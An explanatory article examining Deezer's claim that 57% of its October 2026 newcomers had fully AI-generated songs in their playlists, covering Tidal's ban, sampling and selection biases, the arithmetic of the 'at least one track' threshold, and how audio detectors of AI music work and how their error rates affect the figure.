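# Deezer's finding that 57% of people have AI-generated songs in their playlists

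## What Deezer and Tidal announced in November 2026

Deezer, a French music streaming service, reported on 17 November 2026 that nearly 57% of the more than 53,000 people who joined it in October already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. A fully AI-generated track is a recording made entirely by software, including the voice and instruments. These people had brought their saved music from other streaming services, so they had picked up the tracks there. On 24 November, Tidal, another streaming service, announced that it would delete all such tracks from its catalogue and accept no new ones.

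Deezer itself published a shorter version of its finding. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026), the company's press release, opens with three bullet points. The last contrasts the 74% of music streaming users who don't think they have fully AI-generated music in their playlists with the "57% of people" who "actually do". The sentence about the 53,000 newcomers comes several paragraphs later.

The bullet describes people who switched to Deezer in one particular month only as "people". It does add that the number comes from Deezer's internal data on new subscribers from other platforms, so an attentive reader can work out roughly who was counted. The more serious omission is "at least one". Someone with a single AI-generated track among two thousand saved songs counts towards the 57% as much as someone who plays only AI-generated music.

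The bullet also combines figures from two unrelated groups of people. The 74% comes from a survey that the market research company Ipsos ran for Deezer in eight countries, while the 57% comes from Deezer's records of its own new subscribers. "Actually do" wrongly implies that the same listeners were asked about their playlists and then had them checked. Alexis Lanternier, Deezer's chief executive, made the same comparison in the release, speaking of a "significant gap" between what listeners think is in their playlists and what is there. There may well be such a gap, but subtracting one percentage from the other would not give its size, because the two figures describe different people.

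### The two companies

Deezer and Tidal are small services that, like Spotify and Apple Music, sell access to a very large catalogue of recorded music for a monthly fee. In 2025 Spotify had more than 280 million paying subscribers and Deezer had between nine and ten million. Apple and the owner of Tidal do not regularly publish subscriber counts for their services.

Deezer's shares have traded in Paris since 2022. Its largest shareholder when it listed was Access Industries, an investment group that also controlled the record company Warner Music. *Tidal Music takes a stand against AI music* (Giella, 2026) reports that the Scandinavian company Aspiro launched Tidal in 2010, and that the rapper Jay-Z's company bought it in 2015 and presented it as the first streaming service owned by artists. Block, the financial technology company that Jack Dorsey co-founded, has owned Tidal since 2021, when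 it paid nearly $300 million for it. Tidal is known for its audio quality and for working with musicians, according to 404 Media's *Tidal Says It Won't Pay Royalties for AI-Generated Music*.

Deezer's newcomers had built their playlists on other services, so the 57% figure partly reflects the collections of people who until recently used its competitors. Deezer's small size therefore matters less to the figure than one might expect. The competitors have published nothing comparable in connection with either announcement.

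Both companies also had commercial reasons for their announcements. Deezer has made the detection of AI music a large part of its public identity. In June 2026 it opened a free online tool that checks playlists from any of the major services, and in October it promised its users a switch for keeping AI music out of their search results. Houghton (2026), in *TIDAL Bans 100% AI Music, Deleting 29 Million Tracks*, sees Tidal's ban as a bet that music made by humans will set the service apart from its rivals. These interests don't make the numbers wrong, but they are a reason to look closely at how each company arrived at them, since both drew on internal data.

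### What the words mean

A music generator is a service that turns a user's written description, sometimes with lyrics, into a finished recording with singing and accompaniment. Deezer names Suno and Udio among the most prolific, according to Music Business Worldwide. Houghton says Suno accounts for 94% of the tracks that Tidal has tagged as fully AI-generated.

Deezer's "100% AI-generated" and Tidal's "wholly AI-generated" both describe a recording in which generative AI produced every component. One example is "Walk My Walk", a song released under the name Breaking Rust. According to DW's *AI music creates unease as it tops the charts* (2025), AI produced everything in the song, from the instrumentals to the vocals.

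An AI-assisted track, by contrast, is a recording by people who used AI for part of the work, perhaps to mix the song or to separate an older recording into its voices and instruments. Ars Technica's *Bandcamp bans purely AI-generated music from its platform* (2026) describes a spectrum from minor help, such as cleaning up audio or suggesting chord progressions, to full automation. Tracks in the middle are hard to classify. If a band plays its own instruments behind an AI-generated singer, the recording is not wholly synthetic, but many listeners would not quite consider it human either.

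Figures about "AI music" therefore don't always describe the same thing. Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) reports on research by the data company Luminate into how people feel about AI in music, which covers partial uses, such as AI-written lyrics or AI vocals, as well as fully generated songs. Deezer's 57% covers only fully generated songs, so including AI-assisted tracks would give the same figure or a higher one.

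Tidal has said that for now it will act only against AI-generated recordings, not AI-generated compositions, so a track stays if a person sings a melody that software wrote. If a person writes lyrics and has Suno perform them, software that analyzes the audio probably can't distinguish the recording from any other Suno song, because the audio doesn't show who wrote the words.

A playlist is a list of tracks that a user or an editor at the service has put together. A library is everything a user has saved on a service, including playlists. Deezer's release describes the same finding with both words, saying that the new subscribers have AI-generated music "in their library" in one sentence and "in their playlists" in the next. A song can be in a library without being in a playlist, and many people save songs that they never add to one. When people change services, they can import their library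 using software that looks up each saved track in the new service's catalogue and saves the match there.

Importing works because distributors supply most services with largely the same music. Musicians usually pay a distributor, such as DistroKid or TuneCore, to deliver their recordings to many services at once. Someone who uploads AI-generated songs can do the same, so a track saved on one service may also be in another's catalogue. Tidal's measures therefore rely on distributors. Tidal already expected them to flag AI-generated music before delivering it, as The Next Web (2026) reported in June, and from December it forbids them to deliver fully AI-generated tracks.

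The last term is the detector, software that judges from the audio whether a track is fully AI-generated. Deezer built its own and has used it since January 2025. According to Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026), the company has applied for patents on two methods, each of which looks for signatures that distinguish synthetic from authentic audio. Tidal uses a detector from Ircam Amplify, the commercial arm of the French music research institute IRCAM. A detector can produce false flags, which are human-made recordings it marks as AI-generated, and missed tracks, which are AI-generated recordings it fails to mark. Deezer therefore counted people who had at least one track that its detector had marked.

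### The order of events

When Deezer launched its public playlist checker in June 2026, it said that 43% of the people switching to Deezer from other services had AI-generated tracks in their playlists. If the company counted the same way in November, when it reported 57%, the share rose by about 14 percentage points.

Tidal first acted on 29 June, when it published a policy on AI-generated music. The service would still accept such music but would label it and pay no royalties for it, according to Music Business Worldwide's *TIDAL to automatically tag AI-generated music… and block it from earning royalties*. The policy took effect on 15 July.

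The 53,000 people in Deezer's count joined the service in October. On 13 October, Wendel (2026) announced in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* that the search switch was planned for the end of the year. Wendel also reported that Deezer had detected more than 42 million AI-generated tracks and kept them out of its recommendations.

Deezer's release of 17 November was mainly about the Ipsos survey, and its headline concerns the 80% of respondents who want labels on AI music. The playlist figure takes up only one bullet point and a couple of sentences. *Deezer-Studie* (Schwarzkopp, 2026), a report published the same day in the German trade magazine MusikWoche, covers the survey in some detail but omits the 57% figure.

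On Tuesday 24 November, Tidal announced its ban on AI-generated music, less than five months after saying it would accept such music. Robert Andersen, who leads Tidal's music business, wrote on X that labelling the tracks and withholding royalties had not been enough. The new rules apply from 9 December. Hawkins (2026), in *Tidal Just Went Further Than Spotify Ever Has On AI-Generated Music*, reports that the company expects to remove more than 29 million songs by the end of the year, while Houghton says the removals will finish at the beginning of 2027. Recordings by people who used AI as a tool may stay.

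### Two announcements, two kinds of data

Nothing in the coverage suggests that Tidal's ban, which came a week after Deezer's finding, was a response to it. Giella's article, published on the day of the ban, compares only the two companies' rules and doesn't mention the 57% figure. It lists Deezer among the "smaller music platforms" that label AI music and keep it out of recommendations. An earlier comparison by The Fader (2026) also covers both services, but it dates from June, before either announcement.

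Tidal cited figures from its own deliveries and catalogue as its reasons. Over the previous 90 days, its systems had identified 43% of newly delivered tracks as fully AI-generated, and on 6 November the share passed 60%. The catalogue held about 27 million such tracks, a little over 6% of the total, and 96% of them had no plays in three months. Tidal also said it had removed more than 65,000 tracks that it suspected of using real artists' names.

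These are percentages of tracks, whereas Deezer's 57% is a percentage of people. The two are easy to confuse because so many of the figures are close to one half. Deezer also announced a percentage of tracks in July 2026, when AI-generated music passed 50% of new uploads to its service. That figure measures what distributors deliver each day, and it could rise to 90% without any more listeners saving an AI-generated song, if nobody came across the extra tracks.

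Tidal's 96% and Deezer's 57% can both be true, because a small number of popular songs could put an AI-generated track in a great many libraries even if most such tracks go unplayed. Four per cent of 27 million is a little over a million tracks, each played at least once on Tidal in the three months. Deezer's figure also includes saved tracks that people no longer play. The figures come from different services with different users, too, so they need not fit together exactly.

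Deezer used its own detector, while Tidal uses Ircam Amplify's along with whatever distributors declare. Stereogum's *Tidal Bans AI-Generated Music* (2026) notes that Tidal will remove a track whether the distributor labelled it or Tidal's own tools detected it. The two services could quite possibly classify the same song differently. Tidal's announcement therefore cannot confirm the 57% figure, although both companies are plainly describing the same surge of new recordings.

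Deezer's figure has to be judged on its own. How far it can be trusted depends on who the 53,000 newcomers were, whether their playlists resemble other people's, and how the detector recognised AI-generated tracks. Because a single such track is enough for a person to be counted, one false detection can wrongly add someone to the total. It also matters whether listeners chose the AI-generated songs themselves or got them through someone else's recommendation, and whether they knew the songs were AI-generated when they saved them.

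## How Deezer counted 57%, and whom the figure describes

Deezer calculated the figure from songs that new users transferred from other services, rather than from a survey about AI music, so it doesn't rely on what people remembered or guessed. The figure is still affected by who moves to Deezer and how much music they have saved.

### From saved songs to a percentage

Suppose a woman joins Deezer after six years on Spotify, where she saved 900 songs. She imports them with a tool that Deezer advertises as free and unlimited. The tool copies only information such as titles and artists, not audio, so her new library contains Deezer's own copy of each song the tool can match.

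Deezer can look up which of her matched tracks its detector has already marked as fully AI-generated. If there is at least one, Deezer counts her as having AI-generated songs, as it did about 30,000 of the October newcomers.

Wendel reports the result in two sentences without describing the procedure. The steps above are inferred from how imports work and from the remark that people "already" had the tracks when they joined, so some details could differ. Deezer may have checked only playlists and ignored songs that people had saved individually, in which case the figure for whole libraries would be the same or higher. It may also have included playlists that people follow but didn't make. Someone who follows a stranger's 300-song playlist of sleep music could then count toward the 57% because of a track they have never noticed.

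The count can miss AI-generated songs that aren't in Deezer's catalogue, because the import tool has nothing to match them to. Songs that people upload to YouTube or SoundCloud without a distributor may well be missing from Deezer. Belfiore (2026), in *Deezer : plus de la moitié des titres soumis chaque jour*, reported in July that the company would delete tracks linked to fraud and tracks that nobody had played for several months. If Deezer had deleted an AI-generated song by October, a newcomer could still have it saved on Spotify, but it wouldn't be counted.

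Matching errors can also inflate the figure. Import tools sometimes pick the wrong recording, such as a cover or live version. If they pick an AI-generated imitation under a real artist's name, Deezer counts the newcomer even though they never saved an AI-generated track. This is probably rare, but one such error is enough to count someone because the threshold is a single track.

It is also unclear whether Deezer counted people who imported nothing. It presumably identifies people "joining from other platforms" by their imported libraries, in which case everyone counted imported one. But if the 53,000 include people who started afresh, Deezer could only have counted them as having no AI music. If they were a fifth of the total, for example, the share with AI music among those who did import would be 57% divided by 0.8, or about 71%.

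The two sentences also leave out how many songs people had saved, which countries they live in, which services they came from, what proportion of their songs were matched and how many AI-generated tracks each person had. The last would be the most useful, and Deezer must have had it in some form, since it had to look for marked tracks to find out whether a library contained any.

With this many people, chance has little effect on the figure. If the newcomers were a random sample from a much larger group, the 95% margin of error would be 1.96 × √(0.57 × 0.43 / 53,000), or about 0.4 percentage points either way, compared with about 3 points for a poll of 1,000 people. But the newcomers all chose to move to Deezer in the same month, so they aren't a random sample of streaming users. Counting half a million of them would only measure the habits of such people more precisely.

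### How few AI tracks it takes

The finding that 57% of listeners have AI-generated music in their playlists could be true even if those listeners have very little of it. Most people who read the figure will probably imagine a good deal more.

Let p be the share of all saved tracks that are AI-generated, and suppose that every library holds N tracks, drawn at random. The chance that any one track is not AI-generated is 1 − p. The chance that none of the N tracks is AI-generated is (1 − p) multiplied by itself N times, so the chance of at least one is

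1 − (1 − p)^N.

For this to equal 57%, (1 − p)^N has to equal 0.43. With 1,000 tracks in each library, p is about 0.084%, or one track in 1,200. With 200 tracks, p is about 0.42%, or one in 240. The table gives the same calculation for other library sizes and for Deezer's June figure of 43%.

| Tracks in each library | AI share that gives 43% of people | AI share that gives 57% of people |
|---|---|---|
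| 50 | 1.1% (one in 90) | 1.7% (one in 60) |
| 200 | 0.28% (one in 360) | 0.42% (one in 240) |
| 1,000 | 0.056% (one in 1,800) | 0.084% (one in 1,200) |
| 5,000 | 0.011% (one in 8,900) | 0.017% (one in 5,900) |

In the 57% column, the library size multiplied by the AI share is always about 0.84, which is the average number of AI-generated tracks per person. This average follows from the 43% of people who have none, since the natural logarithm of 0.43 is −0.84. With this average, about 36% of people would have exactly one AI-generated track and 21% would have two or more, so nearly two thirds of the people Deezer counted would have only one.

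People don't fill their libraries at random, though. Someone who likes one AI-generated song may save the whole album, and someone who falls asleep to AI-generated piano music may have hundreds of tracks of it, while a collector of 1970s jazz has none. When AI-generated tracks cluster like this, the average has to be higher to reach the same 57%, because more tracks in a library that already has one don't add anyone to the count.

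If half the newcomers had 0.2 AI-generated tracks on average and the other half had 3.2, about 18% of the first half and 96% of the second would have at least one, which again makes 57% overall. But the average would be 1.7 tracks per person, twice as many as before. A few enthusiasts could raise the average much further. If one newcomer in a hundred had 500 AI-generated tracks, that would add five tracks to the average but at most one percentage point to the 57%.

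The 57% figure also sets a lower limit on the average number of AI-generated tracks per person, without any assumption about randomness. If everyone in the 57% had exactly one such track, the average would be 0.57, and it can't be lower. The figure alone sets no useful upper limit, so it is a poor guide to how much AI-generated music people have saved.

Differences in library size have a similar effect. Suppose half the newcomers have 100 saved tracks and the other half have 1,900, which keeps the average at 1,000. To reach 57%, about one track in 540 would have to be AI-generated, more than twice the share in the simple calculation. About 17% of the people with small libraries would have at least one such track, compared with 97% of those with large ones. A saved track would be equally likely to be AI-generated in both groups, whether people chose AI music or saved it by accident, so the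 gap would come only from the number of songs saved.

The missing library sizes therefore matter. If most newcomers had saved several thousand songs, 57% would be unremarkable, perhaps even low. If most had saved fifty, AI-generated music would make up at least 1% of the songs they had saved.

### Who switches to Deezer

The 53,000 newcomers left the service they were using, which most streaming users don't do in any given month. Some leave over price or sound quality, which probably have little to do with AI music. But Deezer has also given people a reason to join that is directly related to AI music.

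On 13 October, in the middle of the month Deezer counted, Wendel announced the coming switch for search results under a headline promising that users could "fully exclude" AI-generated music. The switch wasn't yet available, but the announcement may have attracted people who already avoid such music. They are likely to have fewer AI-generated tracks than the average listener, if only because they check who made a song before saving it. If many of the newcomers were like this, the 57% is too low for streaming users in general.

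The free playlist scanner, which Deezer opened in June, could have had the opposite effect. According to Deezer, the web page is available in 27 languages, works with more than 20 streaming services and doesn't require a Deezer account. A visitor picks a service and connects their account there. Wieduwilt explains in *Deezer's free AI music detector scans your Spotify or Apple Music library* that the transfer company Tune My Music copies the list of songs, and the visitor then sees what percentage of their saved music is AI-generated. Deezer encourages people to share the result.

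Deezer's *How much AI music is there in your playlists?* lets people scan up to 100 playlists and, further down the page, invites them to "Switch to Deezer in 3 easy steps" by importing their library. The Next Web's *Deezer's new free tool scans your Spotify and Apple Music playlists* (2026) called the scanner a "competitive jab" at the services whose playlists it examines. People who find AI-generated tracks in their Spotify playlists have more reason to switch than people who find none, so those who join Deezer this way would make the 57% too high.

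The figure also depends on whether users delete AI tracks before importing their libraries into Deezer. The scanner highlights the tracks it has flagged, but users have to delete them by hand, according to Business Insider's *Deezer Built a Tool to Call Out AI Music on Streaming Platforms* (2026). A person who does so before importing would count as having no AI music. Importing a library with the flagged tracks still in it is less work, so it is probably more common.

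It isn't obvious which of these effects is larger, but one can calculate how much each could skew the figure. Suppose that 40% of all streaming users have at least one AI-generated track, and that they are twice as likely as the others to switch to Deezer. Then 80 people with AI tracks switch for every 60 without, so 57% of newcomers have them. If people with AI tracks are instead half as likely to switch, 57% among newcomers would mean about 73% among all users.

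It wouldn't take much to overturn the claim that most people have AI-generated music in their playlists. If people with such tracks are a third more likely to switch to Deezer than people without them, the true share is 50%. Explaining away the whole finding is much harder. For the true share to be 20%, people with AI tracks would have to be more than five times as likely to switch. That seems implausible, because so many people change services for other reasons and most listeners in Deezer's own survey don't think they have any AI music to get away from.

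A tilt towards people with AI tracks could easily arise without anyone thinking about AI. People who care enough about music to compare services and move their collections probably have larger libraries than people who mostly listen to whatever the service plays next. Larger libraries are more likely to contain at least one AI-generated track. I would therefore be inclined to

 expect the share among all streaming users to be somewhat below 57%, though library sizes would settle the matter better than guesswork.

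The figure could also depend on where the newcomers live. In the Ipsos survey, 63% of Brazilians believed they had listened to fully AI-generated music at least once, while 46% of Japanese respondents said they never had, compared with 32% across all eight countries. These impressions may be wrong, but they suggest that exposure differs between countries. Deezer's figure could therefore change if many new users joined from Brazil one month and from France the next, even if nobody's habits had changed.

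### From 43% to 57%

The earlier figure of 43% also came from Deezer's own data, as Terroy (2026) reported on 11 June in *Deezer launches free AI music detector for users of major streaming platforms*. Lanternier, the chief executive, rounded it up to "nearly half" in a statement quoted in Music Business Worldwide's *After licensing its AI detection tech to the music industry*.

In June, 57% of the newcomers had no AI-generated tracks, and in October, 57% had at least one, so the two figures are easy to mix up.

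Neither Music Business Worldwide nor The Next Web reports how many people the June figure is based on or which months they joined in. The 14-point rise is still unlikely to be due to chance, because even if Deezer had looked at only 1,000 people in June, the margin of error would have been about 3 points.

If AI-generated tracks were distributed randomly across libraries, 43% would correspond to an average of 0.56 per library and 57% to 0.84. The newcomers in October would then have had about 50% more AI-generated tracks on average than the earlier ones. This ratio doesn't depend on library size, as long as the size was the same both times. If the tracks were clustered, the increase would probably have to be larger, because many of the additional tracks would go to people who already had some. The negative binomial distribution is a standard model for clustered counts. With fairly strong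 clustering (a dispersion parameter of 0.5), its average would have to rise from about 1.0 to 2.2 tracks to produce the same change.

An increase of this size is believable because the supply of AI-generated music was growing quickly. Deezer received about 60,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day in January and 75,000 in June, according to Music Business Worldwide. The company had detected 13.4 million in 2025, and by mid-October 2026 the total since the detector's launch had passed 42 million. A larger supply doesn't necessarily lead people to add more of these tracks to their libraries, especially as AI-generated music makes up only 1% to 3% of streams on Deezer. But people had also had several more months to come across such songs, and they tend to add songs to their libraries more often than they remove them.

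However, the scanner itself may account for part of the rise. It didn't exist when the people behind the June figure switched, but by October it had been available for four months, and some people may have switched because it found AI tracks in their playlists. If the other October newcomers were like the earlier ones, 43% of whom had at least one AI track, then about a quarter of all October newcomers, or some 13,000 people, would have to have switched because of a scan to bring the total up to 57%. That is a lot for a tool that got most of its press coverage in June. A smaller effect is quite possible. If one newcomer in ten had switched for this reason, the share among the others would be about 52%, and most of the rise would remain.

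A change in the detector could also raise the figure without any change in what people save. Deezer has to keep up with new versions of music generators. If it updated the detector to recognise another generator over the summer, songs that had passed as human-made in June would have counted as AI-generated in October. For this to explain the whole rise in the simple calculation, the June detector would have had to find only two thirds of the AI-generated tracks that the October one found. This fits badly with Deezer's claim in June that the detector missed just 2 in 1,000, unless the claim didn't cover a popular generator.

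Larger libraries could raise the figure as much as more AI music could. If the average newcomer had saved 1,000 tracks in the earlier count and 1,500 in October, the share of people with at least one AI-generated track would go from 43% to 57% while the share of AI-generated tracks stayed the same. There is no sign that libraries grew by half that quickly, but a campaign aimed at heavy listeners, or a different mix of countries and former services, could account for part of the rise.

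Deezer may also have counted playlists on one occasion and whole libraries on the other. The June reports are no more consistent about this than the November release. Terroy writes of "playlists" and The Next Web of "libraries". The deletions Deezer announced in July would have tended to lower the percentage, because they left fewer AI-generated tracks for imported songs to match.

Real growth in saved AI-generated music is still the most likely explanation for most of the 14-point rise. The catalogue gained tens of millions of such tracks in ten months, and it would be surprising if people had saved none of them. But two figures, one without a known sample size, aren't enough to establish a trend or predict when the share will reach 70% or 80%.

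### What journalists found in their own playlists

People who have no intention of joining Deezer can use the scanner to check their music, and a few journalists did so when it came out. A Business Insider journalist scanned what she called sizable playlists from Spotify. The import took about ten minutes, and her AI score was 0%. Omar Gallaga, a technology journalist, reports in *Deezer Launches Free Tool to Detect AI-Generated Music in Streaming Playlists* that AI "was hard to find in a sizable Spotify playlist library".

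These results are reasonably consistent with Deezer's figure. By Deezer's own count, more than half of the people who switched to the service in June had no AI-generated music. If journalists were like those people, two chosen at random would both have none about a third of the time. A library in which AI-generated music is hard to find may also still contain a track or two, which would be enough to count its owner among the people with AI music in their playlists.

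Unlike the 57%, the scanner's score is the share of one person's tracks that are AI-generated, which is p in the earlier calculation. Someone with one AI-generated track among 2,000 would have a score of 0.05%, or 0% when rounded to a whole number, but would still count towards the 57%.

Scores that people post online are not a reliable sample either. TechRadar's *Deezer just launched a free site to scan your playlists* compared the scanner with Spotify's yearly summaries and called the result "a stat you'll really want to brag about". People are more likely to brag about a score of 0% than 12%, although a few will post a high score because it shocked them.

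A better test would randomly sample people from several services, most of whom have no plans to switch, and publish the size of each library and the number of AI-generated tracks in it. Deezer could take a step toward this by comparing the scanner visitors who later joined Deezer with those who stayed with their current service. Both groups chose to have their playlists checked, so they aren't typical listeners, but the comparison would at least show whether people with AI-generated tracks are more likely to switch.

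It would still rely on Deezer's own software to identify AI music. The two journalists' tests don't depend on who moves to Deezer, but they use the same detector that produced the 57% figure.

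## How software recognises AI-generated music, and what its errors do to the count

Deezer's detector looks for faint but very regular traces that music generators leave in the audio during their last step, when they turn a compact code into an audible recording. Listeners rarely notice these traces, but a fairly simple program can find them. It is harder to establish how often the program is wrong. Because a person is counted if they have just one AI-generated track, even a tiny error rate can affect the count.

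### From compressed codes to sound

A digital recording is a long list of numbers, usually 44,100 or 48,000 for every second. Producing a song one number at a time would take a great deal of computing, so most generators work with a much shorter code. *AI-Generated Music Detection and its Challenges* (2025), by Afchar, Meseguer-Brocal and Hennequin of Deezer Research, describes two parts that such generators usually have. One is an autoencoder, made up of an encoder that compresses music into code and a decoder that turns code back into sound. The other, which often resembles a language model, produces new code to match the user's prompt, and the decoder then turns this code into the finished song.

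One version of Encodec, a widely used autoencoder, handles audio stored as 48,000 numbers a second. It represents every 320 of those numbers with one step of code, so a second of music takes 150 steps. The decoder gets back to 48,000 numbers a second through four layers, which multiply the number of values by eight, five, four and two.

Each layer in effect inserts zeros between the values it receives, then smooths the result with a short filter. The zeros cause the traces. Suppose a layer receives 6,000 values a second, all of them 1, and outputs 48,000. It puts seven zeros after every 1. This turns the constant signal into a pulse that repeats 6,000 times a second, which is a tone at 6,000 hertz with overtones at 12,000, 18,000 and 24,000. The values inside a real decoder vary with the music, but their average usually isn't zero, and that average turns into a repeating pulse in the same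 way.

*A Fourier Explanation of AI-music Artifacts* (2025), by the same researchers and Kamil Akesbi, gives the general proof. A sound's spectrum shows how much energy it has at each frequency. If a layer receives f values a second and multiplies their number by k, the zeros it inserts copy the spectrum to every multiple of f, including the peak that the constant part forms at zero. The output therefore has peaks at 0, f, 2f and so on, up to half its sampling rate. If k is eight, there are five peaks. The filter could cancel them in principle, but it typically has only a handful of adjustable values, and the next layer copies whatever remains. For Encodec's four layers, the theory predicts 161 peaks, one every 150 hertz.

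This calculation uses only the layers' multiplication factors, so the positions of the peaks shouldn't depend on the music a generator was trained on. To test this, the researchers trained another autoencoder, DAC, twice on one music collection with different random starting values, and once on each of two others. The peaks appeared at the same frequencies all four times, although their heights differed a little. A detector trained on one generator's peaks can therefore recognise that generator's music in different genres, but the peaks change if its developer redesigns the decoder.

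### How a classifier learns the traces

Developers can train a detector on a set of human-made songs and a set of AI-generated ones. If the human-made songs are mostly classical and the AI-generated ones are mostly pop and rap, the detector may learn to recognise classical music instead of AI-generated music.

Afchar and colleagues avoided this by making artificial copies of real songs. They took 25,000 human-made tracks from 16 genres and passed each one through an autoencoder in nine configurations, which gave them 250,000 tracks including the originals. An original and its copies contain the same performance at the same bitrate, so the main difference between them is the traces left by the decoder.

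The researchers then trained a small neural network on snippets lasting 0.8 seconds. The best version, which worked from the strength of each frequency over time, classified 99.8% of the test material correctly. It also recognised 99.9% of 2,500 snippets from 50 songs that the generator MusicGen had produced from text prompts, even though its training set contained no AI-composed music. Every "synthetic" training example was a human performance that had passed through a decoder, so the network had learned to recognise decoders, regardless of who or what had written the music.

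The Fourier paper's detector is simpler still. It averages the spectrum over the whole track, so that melodies and chords blur into a smooth curve while the decoder's peaks stay in place and stand out. It then subtracts the curve, weights what remains at each frequency, and classifies the track by the weighted sum. It has about 10,000 adjustable numbers, compared with 20 million in a rival detector called SpecTTTra.

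In *A Fourier Explanation of AI-music Artifacts*, this method recognised every test track from the versions of Suno and Udio it was trained on, and correctly identified 99.97% of human-made tracks as human-made. It also recognised nearly all the tracks from two older Suno versions it wasn't trained on, but only 39.83% of those from a Udio version it wasn't trained on. The researchers suspect that Udio had changed its architecture between versions.

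Deezer applied for its two patents in December 2024, and the European and US patent offices published the applications in June 2026, according to Wendel. *AI-Music Detection*, the notes to the code published by Afchar, Meseguer Brocal and colleagues, says that the Fourier research led to both applications. Patent offices normally publish an application 18 months after filing, whether or not they later grant a patent. Examiners check whether an invention is new but don't measure its error rate, so the applications are not evidence of accuracy.

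According to the same notes, the published method is only one component of the detector Deezer uses. The company has added several layers that the research paper leaves out, and the results can differ significantly. But the principle seems to be the same. In June 2026 a Deezer spokesperson told Business Insider that the detector looks for small spectral peaks found only in the output of generative models.

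### Unfamiliar generators, old recordings and altered files

Good results on familiar generators don't carry over to unfamiliar ones. When Afchar and colleagues trained their network on a single decoder, it also recognised output from close relatives, such as the same autoencoder at another quality setting. But it classified nearly all output from unrelated decoders as human-made, apparently because it defaults to "human" when it finds no trace it was trained to detect.

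In January 2025, Deezer's innovation chief, Aurelien Herault, acknowledged the general problem but said that the company had built a more robust tool, according to Music Business Worldwide's *10,000 AI tracks uploaded daily to Deezer, platform reveals*. In August, Michigan Public (2025) reported that the tool could still detect only songs from certain generators. By October 2026, Wendel was describing significant progress in detecting AI music without a specific dataset to train on, but Deezer has given no figures for that progress.

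In *MUSEBENCH*, the broadest outside comparison, Liu, Meerza and colleagues (2026) assembled 361,166 tracks and tested 11 detectors, including Deezer's published method and Ircam Amplify's commercial service, which Tidal uses. They trained the Deezer method themselves, first on tracks from all ten generators in the collection and then repeatedly with one generator left out. They tested Ircam Amplify's service as it was, on a smaller sample. The table shows the share of AI-generated tracks that each missed.

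| Generator | Deezer's published method, trained on this generator | Deezer's published method, this generator left out | Ircam Amplify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suno | 1.4% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Udio | 3.6% | 61.3% | 30.4% |
| Stable Audio Open | 1.8% | 92.7% | 46.2% |
| Riffusion | 3.6% | 96.6% | 93.2% |
| Lyria RealTime | 15.6% | 97.3% | 79.2% |

Suno is by far the most important row for streaming services, and both detectors do well there, but the Suno songs in this collection came from versions 2 to 3.5. *Improved Robustness in AI-Generated Music Detection* (Dugelay, Barand and colleagues, 2026), which has two co-authors from Deezer Research, also tested version 5. SpecTTTra, which had trained only on older versions, scored 0.36 out of 1 on a measure that combines missed tracks and false flags, compared with 0.965 on version 3.5. The Fourier method scored 0.998 on version 5 after training on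 it. An old detector can therefore miss songs from a new version, but retraining solves the problem once someone has collected enough examples.

Human-made music can also be unfamiliar to a detector. Liu and colleagues tested nine detectors on 8,672 recordings uploaded to the Free Music Archive before 2010, when none of these generators existed. Deezer's published method did best, but it still wrongly flagged 5.6% of the recordings as AI-generated. A neural network that had made practically no errors on the main collection wrongly flagged about 72%. It had presumably learned some peculiarity of the human recordings in its training data, a problem that the paired recordings in Afchar's first study were meant to avoid.

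Altered files can also escape detection. When Afchar and colleagues made ordinary changes to files, the network sometimes found almost none of the synthetic tracks, though it still recognised more than 99% of human-made ones. Further training on altered examples restored its accuracy. The researchers still expect that "there will always be an unseen manipulation or generation method", and compare a detector to antivirus software that needs regular updates. Dugelay and colleagues designed a detector that withstands one common type of alteration, but did not test it against several others.

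### The error rates Deezer publishes

Deezer says its detector may miss 2 in every 1,000 AI-generated tracks and falsely flag fewer than 1 in 10,000 human-made ones. *Detect AI music*, its sales page for record companies and other services, gives the same limit for false flags, "below 0.01%". Deezer sells the detector and measured both rates itself. It names no outside tester and doesn't say which tracks it used, which generators the AI tracks came from or whether any tracks had been altered.

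The false-flag rate is lower than any researchers have reported for Deezer's published method. The Fourier method wrongly flagged about 0.03% of human-made tracks in its creators' experiment and 2% in the main test by Liu and colleagues. Part of the difference probably comes from the length of the audio. Liu and colleagues gave each detector only ten seconds of a track. When they used 30 seconds, the rate fell to 0.66%, although they also dropped two generators from that test. Deezer can analyse whole songs, and its additional layers may remove further errors.

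A rate this low is difficult to demonstrate with a small test. Making no mistakes on 30,000 randomly chosen human-made tracks would only just support a claim of fewer than 1 error in 10,000 such tracks, at the usual 95% confidence level. Deezer could easily run a much larger test, since it has millions of recordings released before music generators existed. It may well have done so, but it hasn't published the result.

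Deezer's count of its newcomers allows a rough check on its detector's false flags. If the detector flagged 5.6% of human-made tracks, as the published method did with the pre-2010 recordings, more than 99% of people with 100 saved songs would have at least one flagged track. Yet 43% of the newcomers had none. If everyone had 1,000 tracks and errors were spread evenly, the false-flag rate couldn't be above about 1 in 1,200, even if every flag were wrong. Deezer's detector must therefore make far fewer false flags than the published method did in that test, but this check can't show whether the rate is below 1 in 10,000.

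### What false flags do to the 57%

A false flag affects the count only if it is in the library of someone who has no AI-generated tracks. If the detector wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 human-made tracks, the chance that a library of 1,000 such tracks contains no false flag is 0.9999^1,000, or 90.5%. The other 9.5% of these libraries would contain at least one.

Deezer would then have correctly identified only 90.5% of the people who have no AI music. Dividing 43% by 0.905 gives 47.5%, so the true share of people with AI-generated music would be about 52%. With 5,000 tracks per library, the correction is much larger, as the table shows. The last column assumes a false-flag rate ten times lower.

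| Human-made tracks in each library | Libraries with a false flag, at 1 in 10,000 | Corrected share of people, at 1 in 10,000 | Corrected share of people, at 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2% | 56% | 57% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 52% | 57% |
| 5,000 | 39% | 29% | 55% |

If every newcomer had about 8,400 tracks, false flags at the higher rate would produce the whole 57% even if none of the songs were AI-generated. Few people have libraries that large, but the example shows how much the result depends on library size.

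The same detector's flags are much more likely to be correct on new uploads than on saved music. Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, which Wendel says is more than half of all deliveries on peak days. If about as many human-made tracks arrive, a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000 means nine false flags a day against some 90,000 correct ones. Saved music contains far less AI-generated material, so a larger share of its flags are false. In the simple calculation with 1,000 tracks per library, the average newcomer has 0.84 flagged tracks, and 0.1 of those, or roughly one flag in eight, would be false.

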